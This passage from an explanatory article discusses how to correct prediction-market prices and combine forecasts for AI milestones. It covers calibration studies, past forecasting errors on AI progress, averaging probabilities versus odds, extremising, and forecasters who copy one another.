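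Deadline contracts on AI can produce the same illusion. Suppose AGI arrives in March 2028 and a contract with a deadline at the end of 2029 pays out immediately. A study that counts back from the payout would label February's trades "one month to go", although the deadline was still 22 months away when traders made them.

Near the end, weather prices erred in the opposite direction from hockey prices, so a correction that improves hockey prices would make weather prices worse. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied bets on daily maximum temperatures in ten cities. Six hours before the day's peak, outcomes priced at 75 to 95 cents happened about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. Le also found short-range weather prices too extreme, with slopes below 1.

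Qiu and Qiu also tested whether correcting prices helps on new data. They fitted a flexible curve to prices up to the end of May and applied it to July prices. The scores barely changed, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the prices had needed little correction, so correcting the rest had little effect on the overall score.

Separately, Moshrefi found that parlays, combined bets that pay only if every part wins, can be overpriced. Parlays priced at 30 cents won about 24% of the time. For parts from different games, the fair price is roughly the product of the individual prices. Parlays with two to four parts typically cost about that much, but those with eight parts cost 7% more and those with eleven cost 31% more. The individual prices were well calibrated at the time, so the excess arose when traders priced the combination.

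A price for a combination of AI milestones that is above the product of their separate probabilities would not show that traders had overpaid. For example, a robot that can cook dinner and a robot that can clean a house would probably rely on the same advances, so the chance of both arriving by 2030 is higher than the product of the two probabilities.

### What these records say about AI prices

None of these studies separates AI from other subjects. Le's Polymarket data include technology launches, but in an "Other" group that Le did not analyse. When Le left out a subject and predicted its slopes from the rest, the predictions were poor, so using another subject's slope for AI is risky.

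Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe include a technology category with 3,656 settled contracts. Purchases below 10 cents lost about 21% with contracts weighted equally and 19% with dollars weighted equally, though the second figure could be due to chance. A loss of a fifth would make a 5-cent contract worth about 4 cents. This is the most relevant correction available for cheap AI contracts, and it is smaller than many bid-ask spreads.

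*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* comes closer to AI dates, covering 962 settled questions tagged "technical-ai-timelines" and 4,215 tagged "ai". It reports a skill score, which compares the prices' Brier score with that of a forecaster who always predicts the share of questions on that topic that resolved to Yes. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the prices did no better than that forecaster.

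| Topic | Three days after opening | Halfway | Three days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI timelines | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| AI | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| US politics | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

Early prices on AI questions were only slightly more informative than the topic's base rate. Across all topics, prices three days after opening were about 8 percentage points too high, and those on questions that ran for a year added almost no information to the base rate.

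These figures are provisional. The author excluded questions that lasted less than a week or attracted fewer than three traders, but nobody could have known on the third day which questions those would be. After a commenter pointed this out, the author said they would take the post down to revise it. New Year's resolutions made up 6,082 of the questions, and only 16% of those resolved to Yes. They probably account for much of the 8 points, so it would be a mistake to subtract 8 points from the probability on a new AI question.

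### Whether AI has arrived earlier or later than forecast

Forecasters have more often expected AI capabilities too late than too early. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews 38 resolved questions. On three tests of language models, AI reached scores to which superforecasters had assigned probabilities of only 7% to 20%, and specialists 21% to 44%. Superforecasters had assigned a probability of 2.3% to the gold-level result that AI achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), several AI systems had perfect scores a year later.

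*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) also found that forecasters had underestimated progress on earlier benchmarks, but that they had overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. A single correction therefore won't suit all forecasts of AI progress.

One-year forecasts have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers of 421 people with results at the end of 2025:

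| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer security | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

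People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 did about as well on this survey as those who expected it later. A good record over one year is therefore little reason to believe one person's date for AGI over another's.

Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, AI Futures Project's early 2026 review of its own scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, although OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted. The review came before AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems in the autumn.

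In an older sample of 16 numeric questions, *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* found that eight results pointed to faster progress than forecast and eight to slower. Only two results fell between the forecast's quartiles, when about eight should have. If the ranges had been right and the questions unrelated, two or fewer would fall there about one time in 500. The forecasters were far too confident, but they had no consistent bias towards early or late dates.

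Long-range questions are mostly still open. By June 2023, only 69 of the 111 questions in Prieto's tournament had clear answers. Open Philanthropy commissioned the questions in 2019, so none of those 69 can have run for much more than four years. Resolved date questions also overrepresent early arrivals, as the Riemann forecast illustrates. Nobody can yet calculate a slope for contracts on AI in the 2030s.

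### Choosing a correction for a 20-cent AI contract

Correcting the price of a 20-cent contract on a distant AI milestone using the exchanges' past results would lower the estimated probability from 20% to perhaps 8%. This correction calls for caution, because people have given low probabilities to several AI results that then happened. Without a calibration slope for AI contracts, the uncorrected 20% is the most defensible single figure. A reader who believes that AI contracts behave like political ones can report 8% and state that assumption.

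Le's slopes come from raw prices, so they already include any discount for locked-up capital. Anyone who adjusts a price for that discount before applying one of the slopes will correct for it twice.

Past biases may also be shrinking. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a developer whose AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and who said it had already taken the easy money. Others now run similar programs, which profit by trading against predictably wrong prices and so move them towards the right level. A slope fitted to trades from 2021 to 2025 could therefore overcorrect prices in December 2026. Traders have less reason to correct a contract that pays in 2035, because their money would earn more elsewhere.

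### Averaging probabilities or odds

Suppose that one source gives the kitchen test a 10% chance by the end of 2028 and another gives it 40%. The ordinary average is 25%. The other common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, meaning that it multiplies the two odds and takes the square root:

√(1/9 × 2/3) = 0.272, which is a probability of 21%

This is the same as averaging the log-odds. The two rules give similar answers unless the sources disagree sharply and at least one probability is extreme:

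| Two forecasts | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | 40% | 39.6% |
| 10% and 40% | 25% | 21.4% |
| 1% and 40% | 20.5% | 7.6% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

The ordinary average is correct if one of the sources is right and the reader has no idea which. If there is a 50% chance that the true probability is 10% and a 50% chance that it is 40%, the overall probability is 25%.

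Averaging probabilities also keeps a date distribution consistent. Suppose the first source gives 10% by the end of 2028 and 20% by the end of 2029, and the second gives 40% and 60%. The averages are 25% and 40%, which leaves a 15% chance that the milestone is reached during 2029. Averaging the two sources' own figures for that year, 10% and 20%, also gives 15%. With the geometric mean of odds, subtracting the combined 2028 figure from the combined 2029 figure gives 16.6%, but combining the yearly figures directly gives 14.3%.

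The main argument for the geometric mean of the odds is that it gives the same result whether a reader combines the sources before or after updating on news. Suppose two sources give probabilities of 10% and 40%, and a robot demonstration is three times as likely if the milestone will arrive on time as if it won't. After the demonstration, both sources' odds should triple, which raises the probabilities to 25% and 67%. The geometric mean of the odds triples too. With ordinary averages of the probabilities, combining before the update gives 50% and combining afterwards gives 46%.

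The geometric mean is also more sensitive than the ordinary average to differences between small probabilities. Someone who lowers a forecast from 1% to 0.1% is claiming to know much more, but the change hardly affects the ordinary average. But a single careless forecast can dominate the geometric mean. If one source gives 0%, the result is 0%, whatever the other forecasts are.

For AI dates, the ordinary average is usually safer than the geometric mean. Forecasters often disagree about basic assumptions, such as whether current methods can lead to AGI at all, and the average is correct for that kind of disagreement. The geometric mean suits forecasters who share basic assumptions and differ mainly in how they read the evidence.

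### Pushing the result away from 50%

Some forecasting groups "extremise" a combined probability, moving it further from 50% by raising its odds to a power above 1. This is the correction formula with a constant of zero. The argument is that forecasters often hold different evidence, and someone with all of it would be more confident than any of them. Le cites a 2014 paper by Baron and colleagues which showed that extremising can improve forecasts that are too close to 50%.

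The argument does not always justify pushing away from 50%. Suppose that Carla and Dan both start at 20% for the kitchen test. Each then watches a different robot trial and moves to 40%, which multiplies their odds by 2.67. If the trials are independent evidence, a person who saw both should multiply the original odds by 2.67 twice:

0.25 × 2.67 × 2.67 = 1.78, which is a probability of 64%

Averaging the forecasts would give 40%. Raising the corresponding odds to the power 1.5 would lower this to 35%, which is the wrong direction. The combined forecast should move away from the forecasters' shared starting point, which is rarely 50% for an AI milestone.

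Results on AI questions are mixed. Metaculus compared its community forecast with a second forecast that gives more weight to people with good records and then extremises. On 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, the adjusted forecast had the better Brier score, 0.182 against 0.207. On 88 numeric questions it did slightly worse, 0.103 against 0.096, on a measure that averages the Brier score over every possible threshold. One of the analysts explained that the community had been overconfident on its worst numeric questions, and that extremising made this worse. Date forecasts are numeric, so the numeric result is more relevant here. The comparison does not separate the effect of extremising from that of the weights.

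### Forecasters who copy one another

Combining forecasts helps only if each source adds information the others lack. Suppose a reader finds four figures for the same milestone and deadline: 20% on Polymarket, 22% on Kalshi, 20% from a columnist who took it from Polymarket, and 40% on Metaculus. Their average is 25.5%. But the columnist's figure only repeats Polymarket's, and traders who buy on one exchange and sell on the other keep the two prices close together. Treating the exchanges as one source at 21% and averaging that with Metaculus gives 30.5%. Using the geometric mean of the odds instead would give 29.6%, so in this example deciding which sources are separate matters more than choosing how to average them.

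Extremising makes copying more harmful. If three people copied a price of 20% and a reader treated their answers as independent forecasts, each updated from 50%, the combined odds would be 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or a probability of 1.5%.

Partial copying is harder to detect. If Carla publishes 26% and says she gave a market price of 20% a weight of 70%, her own view is 40%, because 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 40% = 26%. A reader who already has the market price should use the 40% instead of the 26%. Most forecasters do not explain their weights, and Metaculus participants can see market prices, so there are usually fewer independent opinions than published forecasts.

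AI forecasters may overlap in the same way. Astral Codex Ten asked two competing systems for the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, and they gave 7% and 8.8%. Systems that were trained on similar text and use the same websites could agree because they make the same mistakes.

Giving the better sources more weight is sensible, but little evidence supports any particular weights. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets* compared 64 questions that appeared on both sites and found Metaculus more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.084 against Manifold's 0.107. However, the person who copied the questions to Manifold chose them by personal preference, and few of them would have concerned distant AI dates. Brier.fyi, run by a developer known as wasabipesto, tracks the accuracy of Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket. On AI,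 the tournament results favour specialists over superforecasters, since the specialists gave roughly two to three times as much probability to the test scores that AI reached. But the specialists may simply have been more optimistic about AI, which would make their forecasts less accurate in a period of slow progress.
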